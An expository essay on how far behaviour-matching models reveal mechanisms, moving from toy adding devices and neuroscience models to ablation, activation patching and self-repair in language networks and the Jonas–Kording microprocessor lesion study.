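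The gears also help with inputs outside the range anyone has tried. Suppose the store in each adding device holds only one digit, so that 11 becomes 1. If nobody ever enters a number above 4, no pair adds up to more than 8, and both devices are always right. A predictor trained on those sums would presumably expect 7, 4 and 5 to give 16. On device B they do, because it stores 4 + 5 = 9. Device A stores 1 instead of 11 and displays 6. With 5, 4 and 7, A is right and B displays 6. Someone who knew the order of the steps and the size of the store could have predicted both mistakes before either device had made one. (She would have to know both. The order alone would have led her to expect 16 every time.)

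The last reason is that people change systems. The gearbox might have a never-used switch on top that disconnects the gears. Wentworth writes that a model trained only on inputs and outputs "will fail completely" when somebody throws it. That is true if nobody threw the switch during the measurements, but a predictor trained on records that included its use could handle it.

Bill Phillips, the economist who also helped to build the water-pipe model of an economy, found that over almost a century, wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Some people concluded that a government could keep unemployment low by permanently accepting higher inflation. But in the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high for several years, because people had come to expect rising prices and acted accordingly. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted that the pattern would break down, using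 simple models of what individuals do when they expect inflation. In 1976 Robert Lucas warned more generally that a pattern in past data may not hold once policymakers try to exploit it.

Behaviour can still reveal something about the inside. If the wheel's position depends only on the crank's current position, the box probably contains no flywheel. Someone who knows how such objects are made can infer more. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found that they were slightly unfair. In 1979, the physicist E. T. Jaynes considered how a craftsman would have made them. The last cut is the hardest to get even, so one axis might be a little longer or shorter than the other two. The hollowed-out pips would also make the 6 side lighter than the 1 side. Jaynes found that these two flaws explained all the bias in the white die, provided that its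 3–4 axis was the short one, which someone could check with calipers if the die were found.

### Possible mechanisms and actual ones

Device B is a good account of how a machine *could* do what device A does, which the philosopher Carl Craver calls a *how-possibly* explanation. A *how-actually* explanation describes the mechanism that really produces the behaviour. Many explanations fall between the two, because they fit what scientists know so far.

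One of Craver's main examples is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. In their equations, the ease with which potassium crosses the membrane of a nerve fibre is proportional to *n*⁴, where *n* varies between 0 and 1 with the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it fitted their measurements well enough. It also matches a possible mechanism. If potassium could pass only when four independent particles were all in position, and each was in position with probability *n*, the chance of it passing would be *n*⁴. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of their equations was no evidence for this mechanism.

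Their caution was justified. Biologists later found that a potassium channel has four matching subunits, much like the four particles in the potassium equation. The sodium equation can be read in a similar way, with the process that shuts the channel independent of the one that opens it, but in real sodium channels the two are coupled. Both equations fitted the data well, even though the obvious mechanism was roughly right for potassium and partly wrong for sodium.

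In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver proposed a standard for explanatory models in neuroscience. The variables in the model must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. A model can meet this standard and still leave out a great deal. Device B fails as a model of device A because B stores the value 8 and nothing in A ever holds an 8. B is *behaviourally faithful* to A, meaning it gives the same outputs on the inputs tested, but it is not *mechanistically faithful*, because its internal steps don't correspond to A's and the same intervention has different effects on the two devices.

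Kaplan and Craver used their standard against a well-known model of finger movements. If you move both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and keep speeding up, at some point they will flip into moving as mirror images. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model describes this with one equation:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, with 0 for mirror-image movement and 180 degrees for parallel movement. Parallel movement is stable only while *b*/*a* is greater than 1/4. The ratio falls as the fingers speed up, and when it drops below 1/4, fingers moving in parallel switch to mirror-image movement. Kaplan and Craver objected that the equation describes this switch without explaining it, because nothing in it stands for a neuron or a muscle.

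Researchers who added random noise to the equation predicted that the fingers would become unsteady just before the flip, and experiments confirmed this. So an equation can correctly predict new observations even if nobody can say which parts of the body its terms correspond to. Mazviita Chirimuuta has also argued that some models in neuroscience explain why a calculation is efficient for neurons to perform, which doesn't require a map of the mechanism. Kaplan and Craver's standard seems right for explanations meant to show what will happen if a particular part is damaged, but it's less clear that every explanation has to meet it.

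Joshua Epstein, who builds simulations of societies, proposed a different test. He argued that researchers haven't explained a social pattern unless they can reproduce it by putting individuals with simple rules into a simulated environment. Epstein and his colleagues tried this for Long House Valley in Arizona, simulating households that grew maize, moved, had children and died between about 800 and 1350. The simulated population rose and fell much as the archaeologists' estimates did. But the real inhabitants abandoned the valley around 1300, while a smaller simulated population remained. The team concluded that the land could still have fed some people and that the last inhabitants probably had other reasons to leave.

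The usual objection is that growing a pattern shows only one way it could arise. Schelling's checkerboard becomes segregated when people have weak preferences about their neighbours, but it would also become segregated if they had strong prejudices or if estate agents steered them to different areas. Epstein accepted this. He thought that growing a pattern was necessary but not sufficient to explain it, and that researchers should choose between successful sets of rules by studying how real individuals behave. Even "necessary" seems too strong, because a mechanic who finds a snapped fan belt has explained why the engine overheated without reproducing the overheating in a model.

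### Good predictions from the wrong dynamics

Neuroscientists have a messier version of the problem with the adding devices. They can record when neurons fire, and they want to know what process produces the firing. Many fit a flexible model to the recordings, check that it predicts new ones, and then interpret the model's parts. In *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, Genkin and Engel (2020) used artificial recordings produced by a known process to test whether this works.

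Their kind of model is like a ball rolling over hilly ground while something jostles it at random. The ball's position *x* is the hidden state of the neurons, and Φ(*x*) is the height of the ground:

dx/dt = −D Φ′(x) + √(2D) ξ(t)

The first term pushes the ball downhill. The second term is the jostling, where ξ is random noise and *D* sets its strength. The ball's position determines how often the neurons fire, but the exact moments are random, so an observer can only estimate the position imprecisely. Each valley is a state in which the activity tends to settle, so the number of valleys is a claim about how the neurons work.

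Genkin and Engel chose a landscape, generated firing from it, and used an algorithm to try to recover the landscape from the firing alone. The algorithm changed its landscape a little at a time to make the training data more probable. They also scored each version on data it hadn't trained on, the standard protection against overfitting, or learning the quirks of one sample. Both scores improved quickly and then levelled off. At some point the algorithm's landscape closely matched the real one, but it then developed hills and valleys that the real one lacked, while its score on new data barely changed. Firing generated from these later landscapes had almost the same averages and correlations as the original firing.

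Choosing the landscape with the best score gave a result close to the truth on some samples, but one with spurious features on others. As Engel put it in Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain*, "A model can make good predictions about data and still be wrong." The new data were noisy too, so when many landscapes had nearly equal scores, chance helped determine which one scored highest.

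This differs somewhat from the case of devices A and B, which we couldn't tell apart with any number of sums. Genkin and Engel's algorithm reliably found the right landscape when they gave it fresh data at every step. Their difficulty came from having limited, noisy data, as every laboratory does.

They solved this by fitting landscapes to separate samples and comparing those of equal complexity. Real features should appear in both, while features that come from noise should differ. They tried this on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where neurons alternate between vigorous and faint firing. The landscapes that agreed across samples had two valleys, which suggests that the neurons switch between two states rather than fluctuate around one. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, published in 2025, uses the same method to choose its models.

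Agreement between samples doesn't rule out a mistake that affects all of them. Genkin, Hughes and Engel (2021), in *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories*, simulated 200 trials of a decision in which the ball rolls down a plain slope and the trial ends when it reaches an edge. When they left this ending rule out of their analysis, a landscape with a false barrier scored better than the true one. This would be a serious error, because barriers distinguish a rival theory, in which the brain jumps to a decision instead of drifting towards it. Splitting the data in half wouldn't help, since the same wrong assumption would favour a barrier in both halves.

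Large neural networks have the same problem. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, trained networks to do various tasks, generated artificial firing from them, and fitted other networks to that firing. One of the original networks remembered which of two signals it had received by shifting the timing of an oscillation. As the networks fitted to it got larger, their match to the true firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect, but the proportion of their internal activity that the original's activity could account for fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The fall is small, but a researcher looking inside the fitted network would have wrongly concluded that the original stored the memory in the rate of firing rather than the timing. Choosing a network by its predictions would have given her one of those whose internal activity was most misleading.

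In another of their tests, a network had to remember the last pulse it had received on each of three channels. Some fitted networks had internal activity almost identical to the original's but none of the stable states that the original used as its memory. The researchers had also inferred the inputs as part of the fitting, and those inputs already contained the remembered values, so the fitted networks did not need to store them.

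### A simulation, a replica or another of the same kind

A researcher who wants a stand-in with working parts must also decide what to make it from. For device A, she could write a program that follows the same steps, build a copy from a wiring diagram, or buy a second device from the same shop.

The program is the easiest to inspect and change, but it contains only what she knew to put in. If she has never heard of the one-digit store, her program will give 16 for 7, 4 and 5. The device from the shop will display 6 because it has the same store. The copy will display 6 only if she happened to use the same kind of store. But when the device from the shop displays 6, she is no closer to knowing why. If she adds a one-digit store to her program and it gives 6, she has a list of parts that is enough to produce the mistake.

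Tsvi Benson-Tilsen uses the name *gemini modeling*, after the twins, for modelling a thing with another instance of it. He was mostly interested in how people understand each other. If Alice believes there is cereal in the cupboard, you can work out what she will do next by entertaining the same belief. You can't have a tree in your head in the same way, but you can find out where one will fall by cutting down another of similar size and shape. Its fibres will twist and snap as the first one's would, so you don't need a theory of how wood breaks.

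For this to work, the twin needs enough of its usual surroundings to behave as it normally would. An engine on a workbench needs petrol and electricity to run, and it will behave more realistically in a moving car, with the right vibration, airflow and load. A human gene in a machine that copies DNA is just a molecule to be copied. Bacteria can read some human genes, but many others contain stretches that a cell has to cut out before it makes the protein, and bacteria usually can't do this. In a mouse embryo, the gene has other genes to switch it on and off and tissues in which its protein can act, though it may not do the same things in people. Benson-Tilsen treats twinning as a matter of degree, and he isn't sure whether a wing in the Wright brothers' wind tunnel had enough of its context to count as a twin.

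The San Francisco Bay Model was partly a replica, because the Army Corps of Engineers had to copy the shape of the bay, and partly a twin, because it used real water, which flowed without anyone having to program it. Copper strips supplied some of the resistance that the water would have met in the real bay.

### When a black box is enough

Working out a system's mechanism takes a lot of effort. Wentworth's *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* compares two ways of getting through a maze. One is to try paths and turn back at dead ends. The other is to look first for a long chain of walls with a single gap, since every route from one side to the other has to go through that gap. Finding the chain can take as long as solving the maze, so it's a waste of time for someone who only needs to get through once, but worthwhile for someone who has to find many routes through the same maze.

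He also describes an experiment in which groups of people moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best settings but got little better at predicting how other settings would do. Nobody had asked them to understand the wheel, and they didn't need to understand it to find the best settings for that ramp.

In the 2020 talk *When Gears Go Wrong*, the forum member mr-hire argued that people should learn the inner workings of their main field and of the problems they most need to solve. For everything else, he said, they can get 80 per cent of the benefit for 20 per cent of the effort by learning only what goes into a theory and what comes out. These figures are a rule of thumb, and he admitted to overstating his case on purpose. Someone in the audience pointed out that it's hard to tell whether a theory applies to your problem if you know none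 of its inner workings.

Scientists can also answer some questions with a predictor alone. *Modern Machine Learning as a Benchmark for Fitting Neural Responses*, from 2018, gives the example of whether a neuron's past activity helps to explain its present activity. Researchers can leave out the past activity and see whether the predictions get worse. Similarly, if someone hides the second number from a program that predicts device A, the program's errors will increase. She then knows that the second number matters, but not whether the device adds it to the first number or to the third.

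For some applications, even that much understanding is unnecessary. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) mentions brain–computer interfaces, for which accurate prediction is useful whatever the mechanism. A paralysed person who moves a cursor through electrodes in her brain needs the cursor to go where she intends. The software doesn't have to work the way her motor cortex does, as long as someone recalibrates it when the signals drift.

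Trusting a mechanism too soon can also be worse than having none. Wentworth repeats the story of manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People in South America removed the poison through an elaborate preparation, though they couldn't necessarily have explained why they did it. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without these steps, which seemed to have no purpose, and people who ate a lot of it slowly became ill. Economists had a similar problem after they took Lucas's advice. Many of the models central banks used before the 2008 financial crisis included the decisions of households and firms, but most had no banks that could fail.

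A modeller can build in the known parts of a system and fit the rest to data. *Identification of flux checkpoints in a metabolic pathway* (2020) compares seven models of some of the reactions by which cells break down sugar. Some were fully mechanistic, some were black boxes and some were a mixture. The best model, a mixture, was the only one that predicted the rate of the reactions very well whichever enzyme the researchers varied, and its typical error on new data was a seventh of the next best model's. This is only one pathway, and several of the other models that used known chemistry did poorly.

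A newer approach uses large networks to look for mechanisms. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) describes a system that uses them to write short models of how people and animals learn, and selects those models for both simplicity and fit. This could make how-possibly explanations much easier to produce. A researcher can read such a model and work out what it implies about the brain, but she still has to find out whether the brain works that way.

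### Wrong mechanisms that agree

Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety, admits that most proposed mechanisms are wrong but thinks people should propose them anyway. His *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models* (2022) considers whether future AI systems will choose what to do by explicitly searching through possible plans. He thinks they are much more likely to do something stranger, but "something stranger" covers too many possibilities to predict anything, while explicit search does yield predictions. He advises working out several different mechanisms and checking whether they lead to the same prediction. If they do, the prediction may well be right even if every mechanism is wrong.

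Biologists have argued about whether agreement between models is evidence that they are right since 1966, when Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober later objected that models which agree may all share the same false assumption. One reader of Hubinger's essay raised a different objection, that equally plausible mechanisms can lead to completely different predictions when nothing constrains their behaviour, as with questions about the distant future. The reader argued that training does provide a constraint, because it forces an AI system to accomplish its objective, so many different mechanisms would have to behave in similar ways.

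Both the advice and the objection apply to the adding devices. Suppose someone can't decide whether a sealed device is an A or a B. On either theory, if she enters 2, 3 and 5 and sets the stored value to zero, the display will show less than 10. If the device instead stores the sum of the first and third numbers, it will display 3, so the shared prediction will be right even though both theories are wrong. But both theories also assume that the device keeps only one copy of what it stores. If it switches to a spare copy when the first one fails, it will still display 10.

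## Running and ablating a neural network

Anyone with a neural network's files can see every part of it, including any spare copies of parts, though they may not recognise the spares. Copying the weights and the short program that uses them produces a second network that gives the same output on every input, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. The second network also responds in the same way to every intervention, so it is both behaviourally and mechanistically faithful to the original.

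An exact copy of a neural network is the most faithful stand-in possible, but it is no easier to understand than the original. The same is true of Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a cat used as a model of a cat. The network's owner can at least ablate parts of the copy and start again with a fresh one.

### Short code and millions of weights

A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. Training spreads what the network learns over millions of weights. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that they understand the code and can teach it to students, but nobody they know feels they grasp how the trained network works. They think people can only understand things that have a compact description, and that a trained network may not have one.

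They illustrate this with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. If a game of Go lasts 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices at each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, reasonable games. A rule that eliminated half of them would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Go players have discovered many rules of this kind, and each one helps a little.

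But a game that can be played in a huge number of ways can still have a simple rule for winning. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and with enough counters there are more possible games than in Go. Yet a short calculation gives the right move in every position that a player can win. Better evidence that Go has no such rule is that people have written books about it for centuries without finding one.

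Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that recognise objects to be hard to compress because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Most adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, facts they couldn't have worked out from a general principle. As of 2019, researchers couldn't easily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand the smaller networks either. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to study how brains develop and learn, which may have a short description, rather than what brains contain afterwards.

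This is a good argument against expecting a short description of everything a network does, but it is less convincing about how a network does one particular thing. Nobody can compress a telephone directory into a paragraph, but one sentence can explain how to find a number in it. Similarly, a network might store a million facts and look them all up in the same way. Lillicrap and Kording knew that researchers were already removing units from networks to find out how they do particular things, and thought the results fell far short of understanding.

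### An alien computer

Another difficulty is that people may not have the ideas they need to interpret what they find. A dialogue between two speakers, Red and Blue, illustrates this with explorers who find a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. The explorers can record its memory, whose cells switch between charged and uncharged, but they don't know what program it is running. Red and Blue discuss how anyone could find out.

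To make the problem easier, Red supposes that the program uses a hash table and that the investigator has never heard of one. A hash table lets a program look up stored items without searching through them. To store Anna's phone number, for example, the program might apply a scrambling rule to "Anna", get 417, and put the phone number in slot 417. To look up the number later, it applies the same rule to "Anna" and goes straight to that slot.

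Blue suggests recording the memory and looking for correlations, or simulating various algorithms to see whether any produces similar recordings. Red agrees this would eventually work but thinks it would take far too long. The same table can occupy different parts of the memory on different days. In some programming languages, the scrambling rule also changes each time the program starts, so the same names end up in different slots. An expert on hash tables might still recognise one, but this investigator wouldn't know what to look for.

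An accurate simulation of a system wouldn't necessarily help someone understand it. Red says that someone could simulate the physics of a calculator well enough to predict the result of any intervention, yet understand no more about addition than she needed to write the simulation. Blue adds that an automated search might even produce a useful program that contains a hash table, and whoever ran the search might never learn that the hash table is there. People who train neural networks are often in this position.

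Red sets a higher standard for understanding. An investigator who understands hash tables can build one without the recordings, adapt the idea to a new problem, and explain it to someone else in a few paragraphs. Red advises programming a computer to do something difficult instead of staring at the memory. Someone who has to check a huge list for duplicates may well invent the hash table herself, and then she can recognise it in the alien machine. Red says little about removing parts, but remarks that car parts make more sense after you have taken them out and replaced them with similar ones.

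Red is right that neither recording nor simulation supplies missing ideas. But the advice works only if the aliens solved their problems in roughly the way people would. A researcher with a neural network can also intervene, whereas the explorers could only record. Interventions won't give her the idea of a hash table, but she can use them to find out that an idea she already has is wrong.

### How to do an ablation

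The researcher first chooses a behaviour and a way to measure it. Suppose she wants to know how a network completes "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San" with "Francisco". She could measure the output score for "Francisco", but the network's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. Researchers therefore often subtract the average of all the scores from the answer's score, or compare the scores of two possible answers.

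A researcher's choice of measure can change the result of an ablation. Suppose the network gives "Francisco" a score of 14 and "Diego" a score of 9 after the word "San", and the scores fall to 12 and 7 when she removes one attention head. "Francisco" has lost 2 points but is still 5 ahead of "Diego". The head may help the network produce a city name after "San", but it apparently doesn't help it choose between these two cities.

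After choosing a measure, the researcher runs the network normally and saves all the activations. She then runs it again on the same text, overwrites the output of one part, lets the rest of the calculation run, and compares the two results. She repeats this on many texts, since the part may matter for only some of them.

She also has to decide what to write in place of the part's output. There are five common choices.

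| Intervention | What replaces the part's output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What happens if the part contributes nothing at all? |
| Mean ablation | The part's average output over many inputs | What difference does it make that the output is not at its average here? |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another input, picked at random | What happens if the part responds to the wrong text? |
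| Optimal ablation | The constant that harms the network's performance least | How much does the network need this part to vary with the input? |
| Activation patching | Its output on another input, which the researcher chooses | Does the part carry the information that differs between the two inputs? |

Suppose a unit's output averages 5.0 over many inputs, is 5.2 on this one, and feeds the final score with a weight of 1. Zero ablation lowers the score by 5.2, while mean ablation lowers it by only 0.2. Nearly all the effect of zero ablation comes from removing the average output of 5.0, which doesn't depend on this particular text. The 5.2 is relevant to an engineer who wants to delete the unit to save memory, though she could make up most of the loss by adding a fixed 5.0 elsewhere. If the goal is to find out what this text changed, the relevant figure is 0.2.

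With resample ablation, the result depends on which other text is drawn. If the unit's output on that text was 4.7, the score falls by 0.5, and if it was 5.5, the score rises by 0.3. Over many draws, the score falls by 0.2 on average, the same as with mean ablation, because this unit's output is added directly to the score.

Other units work more like switches. One might output 0 when the text is English and 10 when it is French, in a network whose input is English 70 per cent of the time and French otherwise. Later parts of the network write English when they receive 0, French when they receive 10, and nonsense when they receive anything else. The unit's average output is 3, so mean ablation makes the network write nonsense every time. Resample ablation gives the right language 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The optimal constant is 0, which gives the right language 70 per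 cent of the time.

Optimal ablation measures the switch's importance most fairly, because a network that couldn't detect the language would do best to assume English. Mean ablation greatly overstates the switch's importance, because it sets the unit to a value it never produces. Zero ablation happens to give the same result as optimal ablation here, but if 10 had meant English, zero ablation would have left the network right only 30 per cent of the time.

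Activation patching can show what kind of information a part carries. The researcher runs the network on "The Alamo is in San", where the right answer is "Antonio", and saves one head's output at the word "San". She then runs the network on the sentence about the bridge and replaces the same head's output at "San" with the saved one. If the score for "Antonio" rises and the score for "Francisco" falls, the head carries information that helps determine the city. She can also patch in the other direction, from the bridge to the Alamo. If "Francisco" then becomes the top answer, that head's output is enough to switch the answer in an otherwise unchanged run.

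### Backups and erasers

An ablation can make an important part look unimportant. Suppose the score for the right answer is 4, with 3 from part A and 1 from the other parts. When a researcher removes A, a backup part that had supplied 0 starts to supply 2. The score falls by only 1, to 3, so A looks no more important than a part that supplied 1 and had no backup.

Removing only the backup changes nothing, because it was supplying 0. If the researcher removes both, the score falls by 3. She couldn't have predicted this by adding the results of the separate ablations, which were 1 and 0.

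A's *direct effect* is 3, the amount it supplies with everything else held fixed. Its *total effect* is 1, the change in the score when the rest of the network can respond. Researchers call the difference of 2 *self-repair*.

But the same numbers can arise without a backup. Suppose A supplies 3, the other parts supply 3, and an eraser reads A's output and subtracts 2, so the score is again 4. If the researcher removes A, the eraser subtracts 0 and the score is 3. A's direct effect is still 3 and its total effect is still 1. To tell the two cases apart, she needs to measure the second part's contribution before the ablation as well as after. A backup's contribution goes from 0 to 2, while an eraser's goes from −2 to 0.

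In most language networks, direct effects are fairly easy to calculate. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the network rescales the final total and multiplies it by fixed weights to get the scores. A researcher can apply the same rescaling and weights to one part's contribution to see how much it added to a score.

### Self-repair in language networks

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a seven-billion-weight language network at Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. Each of the network's 32 layers had a set of attention heads and a set of feedforward units. They ablated one set at a time by replacing its outputs with those from 15 other prompts, a method called resample ablation, and measured the score of the network's original top-scoring answer.

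The researchers expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, after they removed the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 contributed much more. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

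In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, later parts made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. The relation was most regular at layer 23, where the direct effect of the removed heads accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. Almost all the compensation after layer 23 came from the sets of simple units, which normally lower the preferred answer's score and now lowered it less. The name "hydra" describes this poorly because it suggests that backups took over from the removed heads.

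An earlier team had found backup heads in GPT-2 Small, a language network from OpenAI, and suggested that dropout had produced them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it could train the network to work without them. DeepMind trained its network without dropout, and self-repair appeared anyway. Dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may make it more likely.

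DeepMind's team had removed whole layers and used only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads and used ordinary text. They ran one network, Pythia-1B, on a million tokens (words and pieces of words) from its training data. They found self-repair in networks of several families and sizes. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so self-repair is the difference, 0.3.

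The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one word to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the later parts overcompensated, and the right answer's score went up when Rushing and Nanda removed a head that had been supporting it. Averages hide this variation, so a head may seem partly repaired when the repair is nearly complete for one word and absent for the next.

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair after removing heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later heads or units can compensate. This self-repair came from the rescaling step, in which the network divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the network divides what remains by a smaller number. Suppose the right answer has a score of 15, of which a head supplies 0.5. Removing the head should lower the score to 14.5, but if the rescaling makes everything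 2 per cent larger, the score will be 14.79, a fall of only 0.21.

Nothing acts as a backup in this case. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They limited each measurement to between 0 and 100 per cent so that extreme values wouldn't dominate the average, and they advise against treating the figure as precise.

The choice of ablation affects this too. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in a smaller network, on the 2 per cent of words where it contributed most. The divisor shrank for 91 per cent of those words under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the divisor at its normal value during the experiment. More generally, an ablation can put a network into a state that no text would produce, and nothing in training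 makes it behave sensibly there.

Some of the compensation did come from erasers, and often from only a few units. The last layer of the network Llama-7B has 11,008 simple units. After Rushing and Nanda removed one head, the strongest compensating unit often made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect by itself. But different units did this on different texts. In one of the smaller networks, no unit was among the ten biggest contributors to the compensation for more than 16 per cent of the words they examined. A researcher therefore can't solve the problem by finding a head's backup once and removing it every time.

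It is still unclear why networks repair themselves, since nobody removes their heads in normal use. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that the running total is an estimate of the answer, which each layer refines. If an earlier head hasn't improved the estimate, a later one has more left to improve. The backup heads in GPT-2 fit this idea, because they do the same job as the main heads on some other texts. But heads that do very basic jobs, such as looking at the previous word, don't seem to have backups.

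Self-repair is less of a problem if the goal is only to find which parts matter. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when self-repair hides half or even two-thirds of their effect. Borderline parts are harder to classify, and so are parts whose removal the network fully compensates for.

Layers also partly cancel what other layers add when the network is intact. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what different layers add to the running total on about 100,000 words and pieces of words. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for contributions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven families of networks, the average for neighbouring layers was around −0.2, which means the second layer cancels a fifth of the first layer's contribution if the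 two contributions are equally large.

Layers further apart didn't oppose each other in this way. The pattern was absent early in training and strengthened as training continued. When Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on layers, the next layer adjusted its correction to the strength of the contribution before it. If a layer makes a large contribution that the next one partly cancels, removing the earlier layer will also remove some of the cancelling, as with the eraser.

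This can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show the pattern. The pattern still affects how researchers should read a network's activations. Many current methods assume that what a layer writes stays in the running total for later layers to use, but some of it is gone one layer later.

### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists have used ablation for much longer than AI researchers, although they usually call the damage a lesion. In Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. She picks out the few whose only fault is that they don't display video properly, and finds that they all have a damaged video card. She finds the parts needed for the disks and the USB ports the same way. Her map of which parts are needed for which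 functions is correct and would be useful in a repair shop, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried something similar on a real chip, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers already understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check what neuroscience methods revealed against how it actually works.

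Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the circuits under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected. From this they built a simulation accurate enough to run the original software. Jonas and Kording used it to run ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as if they were three behaviours of an animal. The games ran without a player because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick.

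They then damaged one transistor at a time and restarted each game. They forced the transistor's input high, which left it permanently switched on, rather than deleting it. A game counted as failed if the system didn't draw the first picture on the screen.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them is presumably slightly wrong.)

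About 5 per cent of the transistors were necessary for one game and not for the other two. The transistors form simple circuits, such as one that adds two binary digits, and any program can use them. If only Donkey Kong happens to need a particular circuit before it draws its first picture, damage to that circuit will stop only Donkey Kong. A fourth game that needed the same circuit would also fail. A neuroscientist who saw the same pattern in brain cells might conclude that the cells were specific to Donkey Kong, which Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

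The details of the experiment also affect which transistors seem to matter. Forcing a transistor on will have little effect if it is almost always on anyway, but the chip might fail if the same transistor were forced off. A circuit that Donkey Kong uses only when Mario jumps would appear in the top row of the table, because the game can draw its first picture without that circuit. The ablation correctly shows which games can start with a given transistor stuck on, but that isn't enough to establish what the transistor does.

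This chip also has much less redundancy than a brain, and nothing in it learns to take over from a damaged part, so backups can't be the main reason the lesions were so uninformative. The behaviours were too complicated, since starting any of these games requires the chip to fetch instructions, do arithmetic and store results over and over. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the lesions if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, since they could then have looked for one. Red makes much the same point about hash tables.

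They tried several other methods from neuroscience, with similar results. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, much as some brain cells respond to light, but none of the examples they showed played a direct role in setting that brightness. When they averaged the activity in different regions of the chip, they saw rhythms much like brain waves, but they learned little from these about how information moved around the chip.

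They also used Granger causality, a method that tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. It correctly indicated that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect its accumulator, where the results of arithmetic go. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These signals are important, but an engineer couldn't have worked out from them how the chip carries out an instruction.

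Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain differs from a microprocessor. Its cells are far more varied and have many more connections, and some methods may suit it better. But the two researchers had complete recordings and a perfect wiring diagram of the microprocessor, and they could break any part they liked. The study therefore seems to be good evidence that more data alone won't be enough.

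### Testing the methods on networks

Artificial neural networks may be a fairer test of neuroscience methods than a games console, because their units are at least loosely based on brain cells and they learn their tasks. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes that neuroscientists try their methods on many different networks and publish all the results, including the failures. Planning the tests in advance would prevent researchers from quietly dropping the methods that didn't work.

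She suggests four grades for methods. The lowest is for a method that finds nothing anyone can interpret. The next is for one that gives people some intuition but nothing they can act on. A method earns the third grade if its results suggest a specific new experiment, and the highest if that experiment then comes out as predicted.

One of Lindsay's examples is a network that reads handwritten digits in images with various kinds of visual noise. A neuroscientist might use a method that separates the network's activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If the separation is real, removing the noise patterns should make the network better at reading digits. The neuroscientist can try this in an afternoon, whereas the equivalent experiment on an animal may be impossible. Lindsay describes this test but didn't run it.

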